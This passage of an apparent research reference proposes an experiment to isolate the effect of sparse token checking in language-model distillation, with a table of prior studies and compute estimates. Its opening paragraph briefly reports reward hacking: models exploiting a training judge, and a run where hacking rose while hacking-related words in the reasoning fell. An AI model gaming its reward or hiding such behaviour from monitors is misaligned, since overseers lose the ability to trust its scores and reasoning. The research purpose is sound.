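The judge that evaluates the text should not have been used in training. If its score was part of the reward, the model may have learned to exploit its mistakes, and a high score no longer means that the text is good. For example, in Google's small run with a training signal on the reasoning, words related to hacking became less common while hacking itself increased. Choosing the final checkpoint by the judge's score creates a milder version of the same problem. A different model from the same family may share the judge's weaknesses, so human ratings are still necessary.

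### A comparison that would isolate sparse checking

The experiment below is this reference's own proposal. It would start with one student, one teacher and one set of problems, and give every run the same number of updates. One version would train on every token. The others would train on 50%, 20% or 1% of the tokens, or on two tokens per response, with the tokens chosen at random or by a fixed rule, such as picking those with the most extreme teacher scores. Each version would run with and without a KL penalty covering the whole response. Raters would then score the text without knowing which version produced it.

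Published studies already include much of this:

| Part of the design | Where it already exists |
|---|---|
| Same model, data and number of updates, with five runs per method | Sang and colleagues |
| Full, random and fixed selection | Sang and colleagues, training on about half the tokens; Liu and colleagues, on well under 1% |
| Several levels of trained coverage | Liu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues, in three model families |
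| Sparse training with and without a full KL penalty | Missing from Sang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who all used masks without one |
| Blind ratings of the text | Missing from the same three studies |

In distillation, a mask reduces the number of checked and trained tokens together, so these runs alone could not show which reduction caused any damage. Four more versions could separate the two effects by checking either the whole response or two random tokens, and training on either the whole response or two random tokens. In each version, the trainer would average the teacher's scores over the checked tokens, subtract a baseline, and give the result to every trained token as its advantage. If the text gets worse when only two tokens are checked but all are trained, and not when all are checked and trained, sparse checking is the likely cause.

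Models trained for the same number of updates may not have learned the same amount. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on one random token per response usually improved the student models much less than full training did. A model that has learned less may also have drifted less, so the analysis should compare checkpoints with similar accuracy as well as checkpoints with the same number of updates.

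With five runs of each version, the main design needs 90 runs. Liu and colleagues report 5 to 10 hours per experiment, usually on eight GPUs, so the training would take roughly 3,600 to 7,200 GPU-hours, not counting the extra compute for the KL penalty. Their whole project used about 10,000 GPU-hours. Reading the responses could cost more than training, because there would be 2,300 per version, or 460 per run, and more than 41,000 in total. Judge models would have to do most of the reading, with people checking a random sample.
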